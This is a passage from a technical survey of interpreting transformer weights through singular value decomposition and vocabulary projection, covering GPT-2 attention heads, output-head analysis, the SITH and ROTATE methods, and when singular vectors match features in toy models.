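Head 3 moves from one word about a trade or industry to another. Molina describes head 4 as a head for letters and numbers, which fits its write directions. Its read directions look like meaningless fragments unless they are paired with the write directions. For example, "aughter" and "eland" are "Laughter" and "Leland" without the L, and another pair joins "ISTORY" to "H". If this reading is right, the head supplies the missing first letter of a word, and a labeller who saw only the read side would have called it meaningless.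 The last row makes this reading less certain, because "redits", "rossover" and "ameron" all lack a C, but the write side promotes F and K.

Molina also compared the lists with what each head does to the embeddings of common nouns, and found the two consistent. The comparison is not very strict, because Molina added the head's output to the noun's embedding before looking for the nearest tokens, so a head with a small output returns the original noun. Head 10, which Molina labelled as a head for first and last names, returned "time", "life" and "world" unchanged.

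Two results conflict with the idea that readability rises with depth because later layers are closer to the output. On this view, the unembedding matrix's tokens describe late-layer directions well because that matrix reads what late layers write, whereas mainly other layers read what early layers write. An unreadable token list in layer 3 would then be little evidence of whether the direction has a meaning. However, judging by GPT-3's labels, the most readable MLP output directions in GPT-2 medium are in the middle layers, not the last ones. Layer 0 should also be the easiest place to read an OV matrix's input side, because the stream there contains only token and position embeddings, but Molina found no readable pattern there.

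### Replication and newer models

The documentation for *SVDInterpreter*, a tool in the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that numerical instability makes singular vectors differ between devices. It also warns that the library's default settings do not reproduce Millidge and Black's original lists very well.

Rounding differences between devices can mix two singular vectors whose singular values lie close together. Millidge and Black doubt that this affected their OV results much, since the singular values they plotted were reasonably well separated. A vector's sign can also flip, which replaces the whole token list with the one from the other end, so it helps to print both ends when comparing runs. The settings differ too. By default, the library folds the normalisation scales into the weights and centres the matrices that write to the stream, while Millidge and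 Black ignored layer normalisation. This is probably the main cause of the mismatch. If so, some of the published lists depend on how layer normalisation was handled, which one would now do differently, at least for read directions.

All the counts so far come from GPT-2, released in 2019, and there is much less evidence from later language models. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, studied Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model. They first used activations to measure how much each head contributed on web text, code, arithmetic and several languages. Some heads mattered for code or for non-English text but hardly at all elsewhere. They then took the SVD of those heads' OV matrices and projected the write directions onto the vocabulary.

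Head 25 of layer 17, which is active on code, has separate directions for identifiers such as "filename" and "className", for Apple software, for Java and for Android. Head 17 of layer 19, another code head, has one for forms of "return". A head active on non-English text promotes French and Italian words along one direction and pieces of Russian, Chinese and Japanese along another. Ferrando and Voita chose the heads by their activity before they saw any tokens, and the tokens mostly match that activity, which is better evidence than a token list alone. The exception is head 17 of layer 13, which is also active on non-English text but has a direction that promotes words about Australia, such as "Queensland", "Sydney" and "Australian", and most of that direction's readable words are English. The published lists cover ten directions in four of the model's 1,024 heads, so they show that the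 method can work on Llama 2 but not how often it does.

More recent work has not filled that gap. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) divides MLP matrices into "detector-effector units", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and controls a paired vector that carries the output's meaning. The paper reports finding the main pathways behind a prediction orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network to explain the model. Its experiments are also on GPT-2 models.

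## Naming directions without relying on top-token lists alone

A list of top tokens can mislead when a direction combines several ideas, or when some tokens rank high only because their vectors are long. Three methods from 2026 try to name directions more carefully, starting from the weights. One decomposes the unembedding matrix, whose singular vectors already score every token. SITH, made for image models, describes a singular vector as a sum of several concepts. ROTATE searches for directions that strongly affect only a few tokens, instead of using singular vectors.

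### Decomposing the unembedding matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, takes the SVD of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, also known as the output head. Each right singular vector $v_i$ is a read direction in the residual stream, and each left singular vector $u_i$ has one entry per vocabulary item. Since

$$W_U\,v_i = \sigma_i\,u_i,$$

sorting the entries of $u_i$ gives the same ranking as vocabulary projection of $v_i$, so no separate projection is needed. The whole analysis takes five lines of code. The pseudo-inverse projection gives $u_i/\sigma_i$, which ranks the tokens in the same order, so the choice between the two projections makes no difference here.

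Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions in three models. He measured how tightly each list clusters by averaging the cosine between the unembedding rows of its tokens. An average near 1 means that the logits of these tokens rise and fall together in any context.

| Model | Shape of $W_U$ | First two singular values | Mean cluster score | Tokens on the most tightly clustered direction |
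|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | 21.76 and 11.44 | 0.14 | punctuation, "and", "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | 409.66 and 107.16 | 0.39 | English words in pre-1800s spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | 135.43 and 22.88 | 0.25 | Korean script |

In GPT-OSS-120B, one direction's top tokens are upper-case words such as "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED", and another's are programming terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Miyashita describes a third as attributes and categories because its top tokens include "Colours", "Batteries" and "Ages", but most of those words are also capitalised plurals. A fourth direction's top tokens are lower-case plurals such as "pizzas", "buses" and "laptops". Written form explains these lists about as well as meaning does. Gemma has a direction with a clearer theme, adverbs such as "needlessly", "conceivably" and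 "inevitably". Its cluster score is only 0.28, below the model's average, so a direction can have a readable theme without a tight cluster.

More broadly, the paper claims that the lists reveal a model's training data. The list for Gemma's top direction contains words printed with the old long s, including early forms of "myself", "House" and "Majesty". Miyashita concludes that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised old books, and that these books dominate the structure of the matrix.

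There is another explanation. Let $h$ be the final normalised stream vector, $p_t$ the probability that the model gives token $t$, and $y_t$ a number that is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Through the output head, plain gradient descent changes the token's row in $W_U$ by an amount proportional to

$$-(p_t - y_t)\,h.$$

For a token that is almost never correct, nearly every training step pushes the row away from $h$. Final stream vectors tend to share a common component, so the rows of rare tokens move in a similar direction and can end up nearly parallel, whatever the tokens mean. Gemma's old spellings fit this pattern. Their cluster score is 0.88, although the words include "house", "Jesus" and "pleasure". Many of the same words also rank highest along three perpendicular directions, which suggests that their rows are long. They may be tokens that entered the tokenizer's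 vocabulary from old books but rarely appeared in the model's training text, which is nearly the opposite of Miyashita's conclusion. Counting the words in Gemma's training text would test this explanation, but that text is not public.

The comparisons between models before and after instruction tuning have a simpler problem, because Miyashita's code prints only the largest positive entries of each $u_i$ and the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. For one direction in Qwen, the printed tokens are brackets in the base model and words from several languages in the instruction-tuned model. He attributes the change to post-training, but a flipped sign could produce it too. Two neighbouring directions could also have swapped places or mixed, since Qwen's second to twentieth singular values all lie between 14.31 and 22.88. Printing both the most positive and most negative entries, and matching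 directions between the models by cosine similarity, would show which of these happened.

The token lists for several Qwen directions also include words that Miyashita considers unfit to publish. He withholds these lists but offers them to researchers on request. The words appear both before and after post-training, and he recommends checking the output head for such words before releasing a model. However, their presence in the matrix is weak evidence of how often the model writes them. Post-training can make a word less likely by changing the stream vectors that reach the output head, without changing the word's own row. Gemma's output head, for example, barely changes in post-training (the cluster scores move by less than 0.003), yet its instruction-tuned version follows instructions. The lists are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test for than for predicting what the model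 will write.

The same SVD gives a score for finding glitch tokens, vocabulary items that a model rarely met in training and that can make its output erratic. For token $t$, with row $w_t$ in $W_U$, the score is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,|u_k[t]| = \sum_k |w_t\cdot v_k|.$$

The right-hand side follows from $W_Uv_k = \sigma_ku_k$ and is the sum of the row's absolute coordinates along the read directions, so it mostly measures the row's length. Miyashita flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean, which make up 2.17 per cent of Gemma's vocabulary and 4.88 per cent of GPT-OSS's. The GPT-OSS candidates include lottery spam and a Chinese token known to cause trouble. Gemma's lowest scorers are mostly single characters and control codes. Miyashita leaves a test against labelled glitch tokens to future work, and row length would be an obvious baseline for it. The method would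 miss rare tokens with long rows, such as the ones Molina found in GPT-2.

### Describing a direction as a sum of concepts

CLIP's image encoder has no vocabulary to project onto, but CLIP also has a text encoder, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors in a shared space. A researcher can therefore embed any phrase and compare it with a direction from the image encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this comparison in SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). The main experiments cover the last four layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which have 16 heads each and 64 singular directions per head, or 4,096 directions in all.

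The simplest approach would be to list the phrases with the highest cosine to a write direction. This works badly when no single phrase fits. A direction for a red apple might return only "red". SITH instead looks for a small set of phrases whose weighted sum reproduces the direction. If $\hat v$ is the direction after the model's final normalisation and projection into the shared space, and $\gamma_j$ are the phrase embeddings, the problem is

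$$\min_c \|c\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big\|\hat v - \sum_j c_j\gamma_j\Big\|^2 \le \epsilon,\qquad c_j \ge 0,$$

where $\|c\|_0$ counts the phrases with nonzero weight. The phrases come from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge with about 1.35 million entries. Trying every combination is impossible, so the algorithm adds one phrase at a time:

1. Pick the phrase with the highest dot product with the residual $r$, the part of the direction not yet explained.
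2. Refit the weights of all chosen phrases, keeping them non-negative.
3. Subtract the weighted sum from the direction to get a new residual, and repeat until there are $K$ phrases.

This is a standard algorithm called non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. It often collects unrelated phrases, because it only tries to reduce the error. SITH's version, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), changes the first step so that it also favours phrases similar to the set $S$ already chosen:

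$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma_i) = r\cdot\gamma_i + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_i\cdot\gamma_j.$$

Suppose the direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the phrases are "red" at $(1, 0)$, "scarlet" at $(0.98, -0.2)$ and "apple" at $(0, 1)$. Their cosines with the direction are 0.8, 0.66 and 0.6, so a list of the two nearest phrases gives "red" and "scarlet" and omits "apple". Matching pursuit also picks "red" first, which leaves the residual $(0, 0.6)$. "Scarlet" now scores −0.12 and "apple" scores 0.6, so matching pursuit adds "apple" and reproduces the direction exactly. With $\lambda = 0.3$, COMP also chooses "apple", which scores 0.6 against 0.17 for "scarlet". With $\lambda = 1$, "scarlet" scores 0.86 against 0.6 for "apple", so COMP would choose "scarlet" and produce a coherent but incomplete description.

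Fidelity was the cosine between a direction and its reconstruction, and GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of each phrase set from 1 to 5. The nearest phrases were coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly, even with 50 phrases. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed them well but gave incoherent sets. COMP best balanced fidelity and coherence.

The coherence ratings favour COMP because the algorithm selects for similar phrases, so a coherent set is weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. Fidelity is a better check, and even 50 phrases did not fully reconstruct every direction. The missing part may not matter much for classification, because replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions hardly lowered accuracy on four image datasets.

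A set of phrases can describe a direction better than a single name. One direction in layer 20 gets "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Any one of these would be misleading alone, but together they suggest the idea of two. In the last layer, head 8 handles colours. Its first direction reads yellowish colours and writes red, the second reads orange and writes purple, and the third reads yellow and writes blue. These names cover only one end of each direction because COMP allows only positive weights. The other end would get different names.

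SITH also needs some data. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, so SITH subtracts the average of each before comparing them. The image average comes from running the model on CC12M, a large dataset of captioned images. The names depend on this average, though computing it takes far less work than recording what each head does on each image.

Fidelity and coherence both fall in earlier layers, much as readability did in GPT-2. The researchers suggest this is partly because early layers carry simple visual features, while ConceptNet consists mostly of high-level concepts. Their other suggested reason is that the projection into the shared space is made for the final layer's output, so it fits earlier layers less well. For the same reason, read directions in the last layer have slightly lower fidelity than write directions.

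### Editing a head through its singular values

A name should help predict what happens when the direction is removed. *From Weights to Concepts* tests this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on backgrounds that do not match their habitats, so a classifier that relies on the background makes many mistakes. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each direction's phrases relate to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular value to zero for every direction that scored at least 3 out of 5.

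| Change to the model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Remove the same number of directions at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Remove whole heads named from their activations | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Remove directions that SITH links to backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control makes this good evidence that the names are informative. But the names only had to separate backgrounds from everything else, which is easier than identifying the exact scene. Removing whole heads achieves most of the gain, and splitting heads into singular directions adds only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points on the worst group.

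Other edits had much smaller effects. To make the model retrieve fewer unsafe images and captions, the researchers zeroed directions strongly related to unsafe content and set the singular values of moderately related ones to −1. A negative value reverses what the direction writes and means the result is no longer strictly an SVD. For unsafe text queries, the rate at which a safe match appeared in the top ten rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent. For unsafe image queries, it rose from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3 per cent for text queries and 62.3 per cent for image queries.

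The researchers also scaled singular values up or down according to how closely each direction's phrases matched a classification task. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 77.5 per cent on flowers, from 36.6 to 36.9 on aircraft and from 50.1 to 50.9 on textures. Random scaling lowered accuracy slightly on all three.

### Searching for directions that affect few tokens

SITH describes a singular vector better but doesn't change the vector. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) question the choice of direction in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, takes the weight vector of one MLP neuron, which often mixes several concepts, and looks for directions near it that each promote or suppress a small group of tokens.

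ROTATE finds these directions using kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For vocabulary scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

The kurtosis values here have 3 subtracted, so that a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. In a vocabulary of ten tokens, if one token scores 9 and the other nine score −1, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 3 and the kurtosis is about 5.1. If five tokens score 3 and five score −3, no single token stands out, and the kurtosis is −2, even though the mean and standard deviation are the same.

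Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether readable neurons have high kurtosis, using "concept vectors" that earlier research had found in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This is less surprising because the concept vectors already had readable vocabulary projections. Kurtosis starts near zero in an untrained model and rises sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learns.

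Given a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE learns a vector $v = Rw$ that minimises

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_Uv)\big) + 1 - \cos(w,v).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the neuron, since otherwise the search could return any high-kurtosis direction in the residual stream. $R$ is the reflection $I - 2hh^\top/\|h\|^2$, where $h$ is a learned vector. Such a reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so the "rotation" is just a convenient way to search over those vectors.

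Each result is called a vocabulary channel. After finding one, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Without masking, repeated searches mostly find the same channel. ROTATE also masks known glitch tokens from the start, because their extreme lengths produce high kurtosis without any meaning. Four runs from different random starting points found much the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

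The main comparison is with sparse autoencoders, networks trained on large numbers of activations to express each one as a sum of a few learned features. Avrahamy and colleagues applied them to weights by taking the features most aligned with each neuron's weight vector. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel or feature using its top tokens and texts that activated it, so naming the channels in this comparison required data, although finding them does not.

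They scored the descriptions for faithfulness and completeness. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 texts that fitted a description and 40 that did not. The description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they showed a judge a text that activated the neuron, and the judge had to pick the matching channel's description from five, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent.

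| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The autoencoder columns use the same description procedure as ROTATE, so the gap comes from the directions, not the prompt. With descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, the autoencoders did slightly better on completeness but still trailed ROTATE. The comparison isn't quite fair, since these autoencoders were trained to reconstruct activations, not neuron weights. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's descriptions also failed the faithfulness test.

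Avrahamy and colleagues found further support by deleting channels. They had the model put a neuron's write vector into words before and after removing one channel. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its top tokens by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel raised their frequency by 14 to 24 per cent. In a similar test on the input side, removing the channel most aligned with a text brought the neuron's activation close to zero. Part of that drop follows from the test's design, because removing a unit-length channel $v$ lowers the neuron's response to $x$ by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$, and they had chosen the channel with the largest $v\cdot x$. The more informative result is that removing other channels left the activation almost unchanged.

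### What ROTATE implies about singular vectors

None of these comparisons includes singular vectors, so they don't show that singular vectors are less readable. ROTATE splits a single neuron's weight vector into parts. The SVD can't do this, because the SVD of one vector returns the same direction, with the vector's length as the singular value. It can only summarise a whole matrix of neurons. It ranks directions by gain, and for an MLP or OV matrix that ranking doesn't depend on the vocabulary. ROTATE's results show that a model's weights contain readable directions that the SVD may not find.

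ROTATE's advantage probably depends on combining high kurtosis with closeness to the neuron and with masking. FastICA, an older algorithm that also extracts high-kurtosis components one after another, scored at or below chance on Gemma, so high kurtosis alone is not enough. A method that repeatedly listed a neuron's top tokens and masked them also scored at or below chance there.

A direct test could repeat the rotation check proposed for GPT-2's attention heads, but use the rotation that maximises kurtosis instead of a random one. Labelling the singular vectors and the rotated directions without knowing which is which would show how much more readable the rotated ones are. The topics of latent semantic analysis also emerge after a rotation, which gives some reason to expect a gain.

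### What counts as a concept

The SVD of the output head favours properties that many tokens share, because it ranks directions by their total squared score over the whole vocabulary. Capital letters, plurals and writing systems fit this well. ROTATE works against such properties. If a direction raises a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary equally and leaves the rest alone, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6,$$

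which is about 995 for one token in a thousand but only 0.25 for one in five. A direction for capitalised words could matter a great deal to the model and never appear as a channel.

SITH can describe a concept that no single phrase matches, but it assumes that a direction's meaning is a positive sum of related phrases and that ConceptNet contains them. This assumption suits colours, materials and places better than an edge at a particular angle. All three methods use words to interpret directions, so they help little with directions that track position or match repeated tokens.

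The methods also differ in whether they require concept directions to be perpendicular. The output-head analysis and SITH get perpendicular directions from the SVD. ROTATE's channels overlap. At the setting that best balanced distinctness against reconstruction, the average absolute cosine between a neuron's channels was 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in Gemma's residual stream. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried subtracting each channel from the weight vector before searching for the next, so that the remainder had no overlap with that channel, but the resulting channels reconstructed the neuron less well than those found by masking.

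## When a singular vector should match a feature

Any matrix has an SVD, even a matrix of random numbers, so finding singular directions in a model's weights does not show that the model uses them. A singular vector should match a feature only if several conditions hold together:

1. Features are linear. The stream vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature.
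2. The component acts on only a few of these features.
3. Those few are nearly perpendicular to one another.
4. The component applies a clearly different gain to each of them.
5. The features that the component should ignore do not pull its read directions away from the ones it should detect.

Suppose a component detects features $b_1,\dots,b_m$ and responds to each $b_k$ by writing $a_k$ with gain $g_k$, so that

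$$W = \sum_k g_k\,a_k b_k^\top.$$

Suppose the $b_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $a_k$ are also perpendicular unit vectors, and the gains are positive and all different. Then this sum is already the SVD of $W$. An SVD with distinct singular values is unique apart from signs, so computing it recovers the features up to sign. In a trained model, these conditions can hold only roughly, and some may fail.

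### Features that are not single directions

Researchers have found many concepts that language models represent as directions, but some concepts seem to need a plane or another small subspace. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week around a circle, and an OV matrix copies the plane of that circle with gain 3. Within the plane, the matrix is $3I$, and

$$3I = 3\,e_1e_1^\top + 3\,e_2e_2^\top = 3\,q_1q_1^\top + 3\,q_2q_2^\top, \qquad q_1 = (0.6, 0.8),\quad q_2 = (-0.8, 0.6).$$

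Both sums are valid SVDs, as is the sum for any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane. The plane affects the model's computation, but the choice of two singular vectors within it is arbitrary, and so are their token lists. Franco and colleagues allow for this by letting a feature match the space spanned by a few singular vectors, which one would then interpret as a group.

Some concepts might not be represented linearly. If a model represented a concept by activating exactly one of two directions, no single dot product could detect it, so no singular vector would match it.

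Another difficulty is that many features have no negative values, while a singular direction has both a positive and a negative end. A text can be more or less French but not negatively French, so the other end of the direction can represent something else. Sometimes both ends represent the same variable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a component in a small model trained on Python code that is positive on an opening double quotation mark and negative on an opening single quotation mark. The model uses this component to close the string with the matching mark.

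A singular vector could also match two unrelated features, one in its positive direction and one in its negative direction. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model's weights into rank-one parts and saw signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, one for positive input and one for negative input.

### Superposition and similar gains

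In superposition, a model represents features as overlapping directions, and it probably represents many more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A 768-dimensional stream has room for at most 768 perpendicular directions, so singular vectors, which are perpendicular to each other, cannot match all the features.

Singular vectors only need to match the features that one matrix uses. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV or QK matrix has at most 64 singular directions, so it's enough for the features that head uses to be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a small random selection of features would be close to perpendicular.

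Millidge and Black found that a readable head often has one broad subject, such as places, so the features it uses are not a random selection. Features for related concepts probably overlap more than features for unrelated ones. The heads with the most readable token lists may therefore have the singular vectors that match individual features least well.

The effect of an overlap between features depends on their gains. Suppose two read features have a cosine of 0.1 and their write features are perpendicular. If the gains are 3 and 1, the top read direction lies within one degree of the stronger feature, and the second lies about six degrees from the weaker one. If the gains are equal, the read directions are the normalised sum and difference of the two features. The sum has a cosine of about 0.74 with each feature, and the difference has a cosine of about 0.67 in absolute value, so each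 singular vector is a mixture of both features.

A head with 64 singular values can easily have neighbouring values that are too close together. If the values fell by a constant ratio and the largest were 16 times the smallest, each would be only about 4.5 per cent larger than the next. At that spacing, a cosine of 0.03 between two neighbouring read features turns the read direction with the larger singular value by about 16 degrees. Its cosine with the feature is still 0.96, so this rotation alone does little harm, but each direction can mix with several neighbours.

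Close singular values also make the vectors sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. The singular vectors of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.99\end{pmatrix}$$

are the coordinate axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by 22.5 degrees, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before. It is therefore worth checking the gaps between neighbouring singular values before naming a direction, and treating vectors with close values as a single subspace.

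### A model with known features

Training might produce features and weights that satisfy these conditions, but this is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows its features in advance. Franco and colleagues therefore built a toy model whose features they could observe. Each input to the model is a list of feature strengths $f_i$. A strength is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model turns the list into a token vector

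$$r = \sum_i f_i\,w_i,$$

where the $w_i$ are learned feature directions, and then tries to recover each strength as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot r + b_i)$. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the model remove some of the interference between overlapping features.

In a simple case of superposition, the model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions by placing them in opposite pairs, one pair per dimension.

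The researchers then added an attention head that scores a query token $r$ against a key token $s$ by $r^\top W_{QK}\,s$. They chose which pairs of features should attract attention by setting a target score,

$$\ell^T(r,s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)},$$

and trained the head to match the softmax of these targets over several keys. The model learned to reconstruct the feature strengths at the same time, so both the feature directions and the head's weights could change.

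In the simplest run, the head had to attend whenever $w_0$ was in the query and $w_1$ was in the key. After training, $W_{QK}$ had one large singular value, whose left singular vector matched $w_0$ and whose right singular vector matched $w_1$. This happens because $W_{QK}w_1$ must have a large dot product with $w_0$ and small ones with all other features, which pulls it towards $w_0$. By the same argument, $W_{QK}^\top w_0$ moves towards $w_1$. Two vectors that a matrix and its transpose map to each other, up to scale, are a singular pair.

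A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to attend to, with targets ranging from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. These 40 features had also become perpendicular to each other and to the other 60, which left only about ten dimensions for those 60.

In a run with four pairs, the matches formed one at a time, starting with the pair that had the highest target. The first left singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the second feature shifted abruptly. The weights and the features therefore adjust to each other during training.

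Franco and colleagues attribute the move to perpendicular directions to the reconstruction loss. If two features overlap, the presence of one looks like a small amount of the other, which adds reconstruction error. They prove a version of this for two key features $y_1$ and $y_2$, where $y_1$ already matches a singular vector and the loss includes the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(y_1\cdot y_2)^2$. If the attention loss can reach its minimum with no overlap, then every arrangement that minimises the total loss has no overlap. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the loss penalises overlap. A language model has no reconstruction loss, so training discourages overlap only when it makes predictions worse.

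The toy head also doesn't share the stream with other heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with up to 64 query features and 64 key features to match, for a total of up to 18,432 directions in a 768-dimensional stream. That many directions can't all be perpendicular to one another, as the toy model's are. Each head's own features could still be nearly perpendicular to one another, but experiments with a single head don't show whether training would produce this.

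The matches held across different numbers of features, head sizes, attention-loss weights and random seeds. They failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4 per cent of tokens, because the pairs were then too rare for the head to learn. Many features of language are rarer than that, although language models train on far more tokens.

### Detecting a feature without pointing along it

The features that a head should ignore also affect its singular vectors. Let $x_i$ be the features that can appear in the query and $y_i$ those that can appear in the keys, and define

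$$\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top.$$

Suppose the head should respond only when $x_1$ meets $y_1$. By Theorem 1 of Franco and colleagues, the trained matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\big)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. This matrix has rank one, so its singular vectors are proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, not to the features themselves.

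The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the head's attention equals the target attention on every input. Two softmaxes agree only if their scores differ by a constant, so the head must match the target's score difference for every pair of keys. Because the random queries and keys cover all directions, only one matrix can match all of these differences.

The inverse matrices come from the choice of target. Ideally, the head would give a score of 1 to the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and 0 to every other pair. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can do this exactly. Franco and colleagues generate the target attention from the matrix above, which is the least-squares fit to these scores. The theorem therefore proves that, when this detector can produce the target, training recovers this detector and no other.

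An example with two query features shows what the inverse does. Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = (1, -0.75),$$

and scaling this to unit length gives the singular vector $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $x_2$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so $x_2$ does not affect it. Its cosine with $x_1$ is 0.8. It detects $x_1$ without pointing along it, because it has turned away from $x_2$.

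Vocabulary projection of this vector would favour tokens that resemble $x_1$ and differ from $x_2$, which is not the same as a list for $x_1$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_X$ undoes the turn:

$$\Sigma_X\,(0.8, -0.6) = (0.8, 0),$$

which points along $x_1$. In a real model, $\Sigma_X$ is unknown because the features are unknown. In the theorem's setting, where all features are equally frequent and independent, it is proportional to the covariance of the activations, which one can measure.

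As a corollary, when features are spread evenly over all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity. Their inverses then only change lengths, so the singular vectors point exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$. This arrangement, called isotropic, can contain more features than dimensions. The ten opposite pairs in the toy model are isotropic. So are three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, for which $\Sigma_X = 1.5\,I$. Superposition therefore does not rule out an exact match for a single pair of features.

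But a singular vector that exactly matches one feature can also respond to others. With three features at 120 degrees to one another, the singular vector for $x_1$ has a dot product of 1 with $x_1$ and −0.5 with each of the other two.

### Features that crowd together

The features of language models are not isotropic. Franco and colleagues measured the deviation by writing

$$\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$$

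for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. The norm of $E_X$, meaning its largest stretching factor, is zero for isotropic features. As a stand-in for the real features of GPT-2 small, they used the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned in each layer, and found norms between 10 and 55.

They also proved a bound on how much singular vectors can differ from features when $E_X$ and $E_Y$ are small. If both have norm $e$, the bound is informative only when $e$ is below about 0.11, which is roughly 90 times smaller than its value in GPT-2's most even layer. The evidence for a realistic model therefore comes from an experiment.

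In that experiment, they fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, made the eight features that the head should use perpendicular to one another, and stretched all 20 along one random direction. They increased the stretch in steps until the norm of $E_X$ reached 50, training only the head's weights at each step. The mean cosine between the features and their nearest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$ improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts.

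A cosine of 0.75 is only somewhat better than chance, because a random direction in ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. The test also stretched the features along only one direction, whereas a real model's features may crowd together along many. Still, the test shows that strong anisotropy does not necessarily destroy the match.

The match between singular vectors and features can also survive rotary position encoding. In a version of the toy model with rotary encoding and a context of 16 tokens, the singular vectors of the plain QK matrix matched three feature pairs whose targets did not depend on distance and one pair whose target did. The model had placed the distance-independent features mainly in the slowly rotating coordinates, where the plain matrix is a good approximation.

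### Sparse attention decomposition

In a real language model, one can't compare singular vectors with features directly, but a match should have a measurable effect on the attention score, which is a sum with one term per singular direction. If a head attends to a pair of tokens because of one or two matched pairs of features, one or two terms should supply most of the score. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reported this pattern in GPT-2 small and used it to trace which heads communicate. After they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually remained, and often only two or three.

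A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so Franco and colleagues decompose the score of one key minus the average score of the others:

$$\tilde\ell_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot r)\,(v_k\cdot d_j), \qquad d_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of keys. They then count the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches $\tilde\ell_j$. If the terms are 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the total is 4 and the count is one.

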